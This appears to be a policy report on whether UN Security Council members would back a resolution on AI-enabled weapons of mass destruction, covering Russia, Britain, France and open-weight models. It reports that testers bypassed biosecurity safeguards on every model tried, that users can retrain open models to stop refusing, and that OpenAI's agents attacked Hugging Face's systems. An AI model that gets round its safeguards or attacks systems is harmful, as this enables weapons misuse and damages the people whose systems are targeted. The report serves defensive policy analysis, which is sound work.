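Russia is behind in AI, and its diplomats tacitly admit it. In 2024, Nebenzia listed the leaders in AI for the Council as the United States, Western Europe, Japan, South Korea, China and India, without including Russia. Since 2022, Western export controls have prevented Russia from legally buying advanced chips. Russian developers have partly caught up by using foreign models that anyone can download. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its own models on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes.

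President Vladimir Putin worries about this dependence. At a conference in November 2026, he warned that foreigners might press a "button" and stop Russia's software working, or secretly use it for their own ends, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He wants Russia to keep developing "sovereign" models and proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036. He also called excessive bans on technology a mistake. A resolution that gave other countries another reason to withhold AI would therefore harm Russia, while a duty to prosecute terrorists who use AI would not.

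The war in Ukraine gives Russia another reason to protect its freedom to use AI in weapons. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U attack drone used AI to search for and select its own targets, and ran on a processor from the American company Nvidia. If the report is correct, Russia depends on foreign technology for some of the weapons it least wants regulated. It could accept a text on non-State actors without giving up such a drone, but it would scrutinize any clause on transferring models or components.

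Russia could also use its veto to bargain. It has little commercial influence over AI, but its vote in the Council counts for as much as the American one. It could ask for softer language on technology restrictions, or for negotiations on a treaty it prefers, in return for letting a draft through. How much it could get depends on how badly another state wants the resolution, and the Trump administration would be unlikely to make concessions to Russia for a text it is ambivalent about.

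The five permanent members have already failed to discuss one narrow agreement on AI. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, urged them to agree not to let AI control nuclear weapons. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reports that substantive talks never began, because of the confrontation over Ukraine and Western efforts to limit Russian and Chinese technology. The proposal was a harder subject than terrorism because it concerned their own arsenals, but its failure still shows that wider disputes can block even a narrow agreement.

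### A Russian treaty against chemical and biological terrorism

Russia has good reason to fear terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In November 1995 Chechen separatists left a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and told a television station where to find it. Three years later Russia proposed a draft treaty against nuclear terrorism, which the General Assembly adopted in 2005. Islamic State, which had used chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq, claimed the March 2024 attack on a concert hall near Moscow, in which gunmen killed more than 140 people.

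In March 2016 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed a convention against chemical terrorism, which Russia soon widened to cover biological terrorism. States that joined would have to make such acts crimes and either prosecute or extradite suspects. Russia argued that the existing bans were aimed mainly at governments. It put the proposal to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but negotiations never started. The Conference has 65 member states, works by consensus, and has not produced a treaty since 1996.

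The United States and several of its allies doubted that a new treaty was needed, because the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions and Resolution 1540 already required states to pass criminal laws. Some also suspected Russia of trying to draw attention away from the Syrian government's chemical attacks. That suspicion was reasonable, since Russia was protecting Syria in the Council at the time. But the leaders of the BRICS countries called for negotiations on the convention several times. The group included China, as well as India, Brazil and South Africa, which had reservations about the Council's lawmaking in 2004.

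The proposal required little of Russia, and a government that wanted quick results would not have taken it to Geneva. Even so, Russia has said for years that the law against chemical and biological terrorism is incomplete, so it would be awkward for Russia to tell the Council that there is no gap. It could more easily argue that a treaty, rather than a resolution, is the proper way to fill it. Russia has successfully pursued a treaty on another technology. It proposed a UN convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024 after negotiations open to every state.

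Western states argued in 2016 that Resolution 1540 made a treaty on terrorism unnecessary. If they sponsored a resolution on AI, Russia could ask why Resolution 1540 does not also make an offence of misusing AI unnecessary.

### Would Russia veto a text limited to terrorists?

Russia could justify a veto by citing its 2024 and 2025 statements, in which its objections to AI on the Council's agenda expressly covered non-proliferation. It also vetoed the 2024 draft resolution on weapons in space, partly because, it argued, the Council was not the place to create new restrictions.

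Russia has taken a different approach to terrorism. It claimed to be one of the initiators of Resolution 1540 and voted for each of the Council's general laws against terrorism. In October 2022 it joined the other fourteen members of the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee in adopting the Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text on terrorists' use of new technologies. A month later it accepted the mention of scientific and technological advances in the resolution renewing the 1540 Committee. In those cases Russia did not insist that another body should deal with terrorists' use of technology.

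Russia therefore seems to object to the forum more because it expects to dislike the result than out of firm principle. A sponsor could make the objection harder to use by presenting the draft as a follow-up to Resolution 1540, under the Council's existing agenda item on non-proliferation. Russia would then not have to accept AI as a subject for the Council. The text could forbid non-State actors to seek these weapons "by any means, including artificial intelligence". States could then decide whom to prosecute without first settling Postnikov's question about what artificial intelligence is.

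Russia could still veto such a draft, most likely over something added to it. An accusation that Russia was misusing AI would probably prompt a veto, as would new powers for the 1540 Committee's experts, which Russia resisted in 2022.

### How Russia would probably vote

Russia would probably abstain on a misuse offence, and it might vote yes if an elected member from outside the Western alliances wrote the text. Russian law already punishes terrorism and the making of weapons of mass destruction, so the duty would require almost nothing new of it. An abstention would let Russia keep saying that the Council is the wrong forum. This forecast is less certain than the one for China, because Russia is much more willing to veto alone and has done so over a text that imposed no new duties.

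Russia would more likely than not veto a duty on developer safeguards. It could tolerate a version in which each government chose its own tests and reported on them in its own words, since that is close to the national controls its deputy ambassador asked for in September 2026. The largest Russian developers include Sberbank, which the state controls, so the government could easily make them comply. But the sponsor would be under pressure to add common standards, and Russia would see those as Western rules backed by the Council's authority.

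Controls on releasing AI models would conflict with Russia's interest in foreign models that it can download and adapt. They would also contradict the resolution on wider access that Russia has just taken through the Second Committee. Russia would veto a Security Council resolution that imposed such controls, or leave the veto to China if China had already said it would use it.

Russia would veto international inspection. It has opposed supranational oversight of AI since the Council's first meeting on the subject, and inspectors looking for chatbots used by terrorists could also learn a good deal about Russian drones. A sponsor could point out that Russia asked in 2022 for an international commission to examine laboratories in Ukraine, but that request did not cover Russian laboratories.

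## Britain and France as likely sponsors

Britain and France are the most likely of the five permanent members to draft a resolution on AI. China has supported the aim for three years without drafting anything, Russia thinks the subject belongs outside the Council, and the United States distrusts international rules on AI that it did not write. Britain and France have both told the Council that they want common rules for the most advanced models, but neither appears to have proposed a binding Council text by early December 2026. They have put their detailed plans into a declaration signed in Paris and a possible G20 agreement.

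### What a sponsor does

Any Council member can submit a draft resolution, but getting one adopted can take months, so timing matters. The year 2027 looks promising because the 1540 Committee must complete a comprehensive review before December, which gives governments a chance to propose additions. Britain will also chair the G20 that year, and the alphabetical rotation should bring it the Council's presidency by July.

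The sponsor writes the first draft, which is an advantage because the other fourteen members negotiate by proposing changes to it. If the draft covers only non-State actors, anyone who wants it to cover armies has to argue for that.

Next, the sponsor clears the text with the other four permanent members. Britain would almost certainly go to Washington first, as it did over Resolution 1540, but Russia and China might resent a draft that Britain, France and the United States had already settled. The sponsor also needs nine votes, which means winning four of the ten elected members if all five permanent members vote yes, or seven if only Britain and France do and the other three abstain.

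Holding the presidency helps a country with the Council's calendar but with little else. According to a UN transcript of a September 2026 press conference, the French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, could not even promise that countries in crisis would speak ahead of the Council's members, because some states objected and the Council settles such matters by consensus.

Britain and France, together with the United States, lead the drafting of resolutions on most of the countries on the Council's agenda. France wrote Resolution 2462 of 2019 on terrorist financing, the closest model for a misuse offence, and Britain promoted the committee included in Resolution 1540.

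Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since December 1989, when both joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution on the American invasion of Panama. Infobae's *Francia quiere presentar resolución que restrinja derecho a veto* (2026) identifies that as France's last veto and reports that 107 countries support a French and Mexican initiative to limit vetoes in cases of crimes against humanity. The initiative would not cover an AI resolution, but it makes France a more credible advocate of compromise.

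The veto record slightly understates how often Britain and France have opposed draft resolutions. Both voted against Russian drafts in 2022 and 2024, and those votes would have counted as vetoes if the drafts had received the nine votes needed to pass.

### Britain's institute and its missing law

Britain brought AI to the Council in July 2023. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, said the world urgently needed to shape the governance of the technology "because AI knows no borders", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. That November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Leading developers also agreed there to let governments test their models before release.

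Britain created an AI Safety Institute to test AI models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute found that non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found that AI gave no clear advantage in the laboratory.

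The institute also tries to break AI models' safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers took about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They got around the safeguards in every system they tested.

These results would help a sponsor more than a developer's report on its own product would, because a government obtained them and could defend them in the Council. They also suggest that a safeguards duty could make misuse slower and harder but not rule it out.

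Britain has been less willing to sign declarations on AI. In February 2025, it and the United States did not sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which 61 countries, including China, signed. The British government cited the national interest, according to PressAfrik's *Sommet de Paris*. It also complained that the text said too little about national security and was vague about global governance. If those complaints were the real reason, a short resolution on weapons of mass destruction should suit Britain better than the Paris declaration did.

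British ministers have told the Council that they see the danger. Woodward, then Britain's ambassador, warned in *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves* that AI and engineering biology could compound each other's risks. Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, a statement to the Council's 2025 debate, that terrorists are among the people who now carry "superhuman expertise" in their smartphones.

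Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, spoke at France's meeting on 23 September 2026. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that he asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, government visibility into what developers do, and stronger defences against misuse. The first two would make up much of a developer safeguards duty. But he named the G20 as the forum for governments to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards", and did not ask the Council to adopt anything.

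The prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four "guardrails": human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, which includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the leaders' summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis relayed by Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, and Burnham will need both the United States and China to agree.

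The G20 could be a useful place to test wording for a Council resolution. All five permanent members belong to it, as do India, Brazil and South Africa, all critics of the Council's lawmaking. If their leaders agreed at the Manchester summit on one sentence about AI and weapons of mass destruction, a sponsor could put it in a draft resolution almost unchanged. But G20 agreements are not binding, and until the summit is over Britain, as host, has a reason to avoid a dispute in the Council that might disrupt it.

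Britain has no general law on frontier AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by December 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). A year later, Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* described the pledge as abandoned. Officials have since threatened developers with legislation if they are not open about new models. The bill Burnham promised in November 2026 concerns cyber security.

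This would not matter for a misuse offence, because British law already punishes making chemical and biological weapons and preparing acts of terrorism. But if Britain proposed a safeguards duty, other governments could ask why it wanted the Council to require something that Parliament had not. The United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers carry out the Council's non-military measures by order, without a new act. The Supreme Court limited that power in 2010, when it struck down an order freezing terrorist suspects' assets, so a duty on AI companies would be safer in a statute.

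### France's argument for the Council

France has argued more directly than Britain that AI is the Council's business. According to Boursorama's *IA*, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called in August 2026 for a "discipline" of AI, with evaluation before deployment, monitoring afterwards and information-sharing about serious incidents. In September France told the Council that AI was making dual-use expertise in biology and chemistry easier to obtain. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) reports that Barrot also told reporters the meeting would discuss misuse by non-State actors. Together, these two points come close to the premise of Resolution 1540.

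Barrot urged states to make the rules together within the United Nations and to create a global mechanism for governing AI, Xinhua reported. On 30 October he added that common rules would need mechanisms to ensure everyone followed them, according to Elbalad News. "Within the United Nations" could refer to a Council resolution or, just as easily, to a General Assembly process.

The way France ran its Council presidency suggests that it was not preparing a resolution on AI. When Bonnafont presented the programme at the start of September, he listed the decisions he expected from the Council, which concerned Sudan, Haiti and Iran. AI appeared only as the subject of an informal dialogue on resolving conflicts, which France organised with Latvia. The meeting on frontier AI took place three weeks later, which left far too little time to negotiate a binding text among fifteen governments.

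President Emmanuel Macron instead sought a declaration outside the UN. On 9 November he gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to launch the Paris Call for AI Safety. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promise to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build ways to shut their models down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties.

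Six states signed the text, according to the news site Arab48: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI also signed. The text is useful to a sponsor because it shows that rival companies can accept the same promises on weapons testing. But neither the United States nor China is on that list, and a promise that companies can drop is much easier to accept than a law.

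France also wants to protect its own industry. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. At the Paris summit in 2025, Macron said that AI needed rules but promised that Europe would simplify its own. Barrot said his "discipline" was not meant to hold back innovation.

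In June 2026 the French defence ministry declared military AI an "essential security interest", on a level with nuclear deterrence, and said the change would help it buy from start-ups (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *France designates military AI as 'essential security interest'*). France would therefore want any resolution to leave state programmes and their suppliers alone.

### Borrowing from the EU AI Act

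A sponsor that wanted to impose a safeguards duty on developers could start from the EU AI Act, which France already has to follow. The Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act's preamble names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the danger that a model lowers the barriers to developing weapons.

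The duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not bind Britain, which left the EU in 2020, but a British company that sells such a model in France must comply. Article 55 contains four duties that a sponsor could adapt.

| What Article 55 requires of developers | What a Council draft could require of states |
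|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Make developers test whether a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Make developers guard against that help before release |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Name a national authority to receive the reports |
| Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack | Make developers secure the weights against theft |

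The second column is deliberately narrower because "systemic risk" in the Act also covers harms to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and the five would never agree on all of those. The last row has the best precedent in Resolution 1540, which requires states to secure sensitive items.

Some parts of the EU's AI Act would not work in a Security Council resolution. The Commission can change the training threshold by itself, but the Security Council would need nine votes and no veto to change a number in a resolution, so the draft should leave the definition to each state. The EU also has an AI Office with powers over companies, whereas a resolution would rely on some 190 governments of very uneven ability. The Act's exemption for AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes would transfer well, because all five permanent members would want the same exemption.

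Washington could object to language taken from the EU's AI Act. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the Trump administration has attacked European technology rules since. Macron made matters worse in November 2026 by saying that France would promote European regulation and push the Americans and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). A sponsor would do better to use the Act's structure without its vocabulary, and to point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting these duties.

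### Washington, Moscow and everyone else

Britain is unlikely to submit a draft that the United States opposes. At the General Assembly in September 2026, it did not join an initiative on global AI rules led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than twenty countries. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought it should have. He said the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because Britain's institute has "special access" to American models, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain took part in the Paris meeting in November, but Arab48 does not list it among the signatories.

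Washington also depends on Britain to some extent. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Washington therefore gets expertise from the arrangement that it does not pay for. British officials could probably use this to persuade the Americans to read a draft on terrorists and biological weapons, but they are much less likely to talk the White House out of a veto.

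France is freer than Britain to annoy Washington, but it needs the American vote just as much. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Kratsios rejected "a global regulatory scheme" at France's own meeting.

Russia would distrust either sponsor. According to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI in the same speech in which he accused Russian agencies of spreading disinformation and trying to interfere in a British election, which Russia denies. Britain and France also help to lead the coalition that supports Ukraine, and in November Burnham announced a thousand long-range drones for Ukraine's forces. Russia voted for French and British texts on terrorism when relations were already poor, so it might still support a resolution from either country,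 but its diplomats would look for a hidden purpose in every clause.

Other states would remember the 2004 complaint that nuclear powers were legislating for everyone else. It would be harder to answer this time, because the sponsors, Britain and France, are both nuclear powers and a safeguards duty would come largely from European law. Even Greece, a friendly European member, has doubts. It told the Council in September 2026 to examine how AI affects peace and security without replacing the bodies that write technical rules, according to FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table*.

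### Sharing the pen

An elected co-sponsor would help with most of these objections. Latvia is the obvious candidate because it has worked on AI with France and set up the Council's informal expert group. However, its ambassador has said that global rules are the General Assembly's job. Denmark argued in September for global governance and for regulating large technology companies, but its term, like Greece's, expires at the end of 2026.

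Bahrain may be a more valuable co-sponsor. It signed the Paris Call, sits on the Council until the end of 2027, and is neither European nor a member of NATO. The elected co-sponsors in 2004 were Spain, Romania and the Philippines, so a partner from outside Europe would have a precedent. A Latin American or African co-sponsor might also bring votes from its own region.

An elected Council member that partnered with Britain and France would want something in return, probably technical help and a promise of access to peaceful technology. It would also have to actually lead the drafting, because Russia treated Japan as an American ally in 2024 and would treat Latvia or Bahrain as a British one if London wrote the draft. The best arrangement might be for the elected member to lead the drafting while Britain supplied the testing evidence and France the legal language. There is little time to arrange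 this, since Latvia and Bahrain both leave the Council a month after the Manchester summit.

### How far each would go

Britain and France would both vote for a misuse offence, and either could sponsor one now without changing much of its own law. France would probably also sponsor a developer safeguards duty, as long as compliance with the EU AI Act counted as compliance with the resolution. Britain would vote for such a duty if the United States were willing to abstain. If the United States threatened a veto, Britain would more likely try to keep the draft from reaching a vote than vote for it over American objections.

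Neither Britain nor France is a natural sponsor of controls on the release of AI models. France would want to protect Mistral, which publishes open models, and Britain would follow the American position fairly closely.

Britain and France's position on inspections is harder to judge. Both already admit international inspectors to chemical plants and civil nuclear sites, and Barrot has asked for mechanisms to ensure compliance. But he has not said who would verify it, and France now guards its military AI as closely as its nuclear deterrent. The two governments would probably support inspections negotiated among states but not ask the Council to impose them. If another member did ask, the United States, China or Russia could veto the draft, so Britain and France could abstain without ending their long record of not using the veto.

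## Open-weight models and industrial policy

Companies in China, the United States and France publish AI models that anyone can download, and their governments want those models to spread. This makes controls on releasing them unpopular with most of the permanent members. Open release also creates a practical problem for any resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, which controls things officials can find, count and stop at a border.

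### Why the controls of 2004 do not fit a file

Officials can apply every control in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 to a uranium centrifuge. They can record its location, guard it, search for it at the border and refuse a licence to export it. If a company posts a model's weights online, thousands of people may hold identical copies by the evening, and officials have no inventory of those copies to check or physical shipment to inspect.

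Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, and people who download them can alter them and pass them on without the developer knowing, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. They don't need a government's permission either. The download usually comes with a software licence, but the MIT licence, which the Chinese company Z.ai chose for its GLM-5.2 model, allows almost any use, and a terrorist would ignore a stricter one.

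The developer also loses control of the safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy that somebody runs at home, and that person can retrain the model to stop refusing. Malicious users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

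Governments have much more power over closed models than over open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, according to the law and security publication Lawfare. The next day Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as having no borders. Z.ai must have prepared the release well before 12 June, so it was hardly a response to the US licence requirement. Once people had downloaded GLM-5.2, no government could have switched it off.

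Export law also tends to exempt published information, on the reasoning that everyone already has it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the American rule of January 2025 on model weights exempted published weights too. A company could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the most obvious being the moment before publication. In August 2025, researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, began to look for others. Their project, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), set out to map how malicious actors could get hold of AI and to judge whether existing non-proliferation rules would stop them. Fifteen months later, Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international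 security*, also for UNIDIR, concluded that policy had not caught up with the spread of open-source AI among such actors.

### What each government has at stake

China probably has the most to lose from a release control. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi (MiMo) all publish model weights, which helps them reach foreign customers. American chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent out abroad, but customers can run a downloadable model on their own machines, which also reassures those who would not send their data to China. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

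The same report notes that in October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the ranking probably understates the use of models from American companies that sell directly to large firms. Still, it shows that the strategy is working in at least part of the market.

President Xi Jinping has also made open-source AI part of China's diplomacy. At the BRICS+ summit, he proposed that member states develop it together, with pooled computing power, shared models and joint training programmes (Hindustan Times, *Two sides to China's open AI proposal*). In September 2026, Fu Cong called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" at the Security Council and asked countries to promote open-source ecosystems, dpa-AFX reported. Developing countries have good reason to like this offer, since few could afford to train such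 models themselves. Fu was also defending open-source models as one of China's more successful technology exports.

The United States wants more American open models and fewer Chinese ones. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open models as strategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research. It left the decision to release them to developers. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged Washington to lower the barriers to such releases. Other American open models include Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam.

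Washington exempted open-weight models even from voluntary checks. An executive order of 3 June 2026 required a framework for testing new models before release, but the framework covered only closed-source models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also said nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told AI companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

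The administration's language about Chinese models has been tougher than its actions. It has discussed making American companies disclose their use of them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction developers that steal American technology through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). By November it had not restricted any Chinese open model. A Council rule would be a poor tool for restricting Chinese models, because it would have to apply equally to Kimi and Muse Glimmer.

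For France, open models offer some independence from both powers. Mistral has built much of its reputation on publishing weights, and France and India have proposed an alternative to Xi's plan based on open-access infrastructure and privacy-protecting data sharing. But France has also accepted some limits through the EU AI Act, whose duties for models with systemic risk apply even to developers that give the weights away. France could therefore support a duty to apply safeguards that covered Mistral without agreeing that a government may forbid a release.

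Sberbank has published versions of its GigaChat models, but Russia still mainly uses models released by other countries. If China and the United States stopped publishing models, Russian developers would have to build from weaker ones or find a government willing to share.

Britain seems to have the smallest commercial stake, since no British company publishes language models that compete with the leading Chinese and American ones. Its AI Security Institute has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones and worked on making the open ones safer.

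### How long before an open model catches up

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. In July the AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks alone. Older estimates were longer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an Epoch figure of six months to a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year.

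Suppose a company finds on 1 January that its new closed model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and the Council opens negotiations the same day. If the Council needs seven months, as it did from Bush's request to the adoption of Resolution 1540, it would adopt the text at the start of August.

| Gap between closed and open models | An open model follows | Position of the negotiations |
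|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch; also the institute's lower figure) | Start of May | Three months from a vote |
| 7 months (the institute's upper figure) | Start of August | Vote about to take place |
| 12 months (top of the older range) | The following January | Resolution five months old |

The example understates how long a response would take. A company would need weeks to confirm such a finding and might not publish it, and governments would then have to persuade each other that it was true. States would also need time to act on the resolution. In 2004 the Council gave them six months just to submit their first reports, and the same deadline here would fall in the following February. By then an open model would have been available for nine months in the fastest case and six in the middle one.

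Epoch and the institute did not measure biological or chemical capability, so these dates are not forecasts for either. An open model could reach the frontier in mathematics while knowing little about pathogens, particularly if its developer removed material about them. It could also catch up faster in biology, where much of the useful information is in public papers. Policy also affects the gap. Dario Amodei argued in an essay for Anthropic in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, stopping distillation would widen the gap.

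The Council would not have to race to respond to a worrying open model if it had already legislated in general terms. Resolution 1540 names no particular pathogen or machine, and a similarly general duty to test any sufficiently capable model before release would already apply when such a model appeared. But a sponsor would have to propose that duty before anyone could point to the danger in a particular open model.

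For weapons of known types, that moment may already have passed. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4.8 as a model that could plausibly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. If open models trail by four months, a comparable one would appear by November. That date is only an extrapolation from the gap, and the tests developers have published on open models are more reassuring.

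### What the tests of open models found

OpenAI ran one of the more convincing tests before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model, as a well-funded attacker might, to be as capable as possible at tasks relevant to biological threats, and let it browse the web. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's "High" threshold for biological risk, though it may have been slightly better at biology than the open models already available. This was good evidence about gpt-oss, but open models have improved a good deal since.

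In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged that releasing Code World Model, its open model for programming, was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe, though a programming model is not a hard case. Meta tested it with public benchmarks, private tests of knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and private tests based on the work of producing harmful agents or harmless stand-ins for them. Meta uses the labels CB1 and CB2 differently from Anthropic. For Meta, CB1 concerns medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 concerns high-impact biological weapons in the hands of experts. If a resolution required states to make developers test for "weapons-related capability", two companies could report passing similarly named tests that cover different threats.

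Reflection AI rated Beam as having a "Limited effect" on both biological and chemical weapons and said outside evaluations supported its conclusions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Glimmer. For the knowledge questions and the BioTIER prompts, the testers gave Beam one attempt at each, without tools or worked examples, but an attacker could ask repeatedly and connect the model to a search engine.

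Comparing a model with others already available measures its marginal risk, the danger its release adds. This is a sensible measure for one developer, since withholding Beam would achieve little if Kimi K3 gave the same help. It works less well for the world as a whole, because if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this, which is a decent argument for a common limit that no single developer has a reason to set.

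Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For some of them, the researchers first removed text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from the training data. These filtered models did as well as the others on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on such text, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text), far more than models given safeguards only after the main training.

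The same researchers found an important weakness in filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. The model would be little use for learning the subject unaided, but it could still help a user understand a paper they had already found.

Protein and genome models raise a separate problem because they work with biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and ESM3's developers left out a large set of viral proteins when training the open version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers later retrained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of the capabilities that the filtering was meant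 to prevent. They could not tell how much protection the filtering had given because they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The paper also describes a technique that produces two versions of a model, one with the sensitive capability and one without, so a company could publish the safer version and offer the other to vetted scientists.

These results suggest that requiring developers to adopt safeguards before release could have some benefit even for open models, but they do not yet suggest a standard that a Council resolution could impose on everyone.

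### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face gave the Council a practical argument for openness. OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July 2026, carrying out about 17,600 actions against its systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*. His team tried to respond with closed models, but the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the team, so it used an Nvidia version of GLM-5.2 instead. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he told the Council. He meant the gap between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

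Closed developers could partly address this complaint by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders, but that would not have helped a company that needed a model during an attack and had not applied in advance. Delangue's business depends on people sharing open models, though that does not make his account of the attack less credible.

Two months earlier, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral, Hugging Face and other companies had made a broader case in a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that many independent researchers can find and fix an open model's weaknesses, whereas outsiders may never learn how a closed model fails.

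Having outside researchers look for flaws has worked well for ordinary open-source software, because most users want the corrected version and install it. Somebody who wants help making a nerve agent will keep the uncorrected model. If researchers discover that a published model is dangerous and warn the public, they could also alert people who want such weapons and had not realised the model could help them.

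Amodei replied that biology may favour the attacker. He feared that a capable enough model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Delangue's example concerned computers, which a company can often repair within days, so it is weak evidence about pathogens. Amodei did not claim to know the answer either, and wanted models tested before release to settle it.

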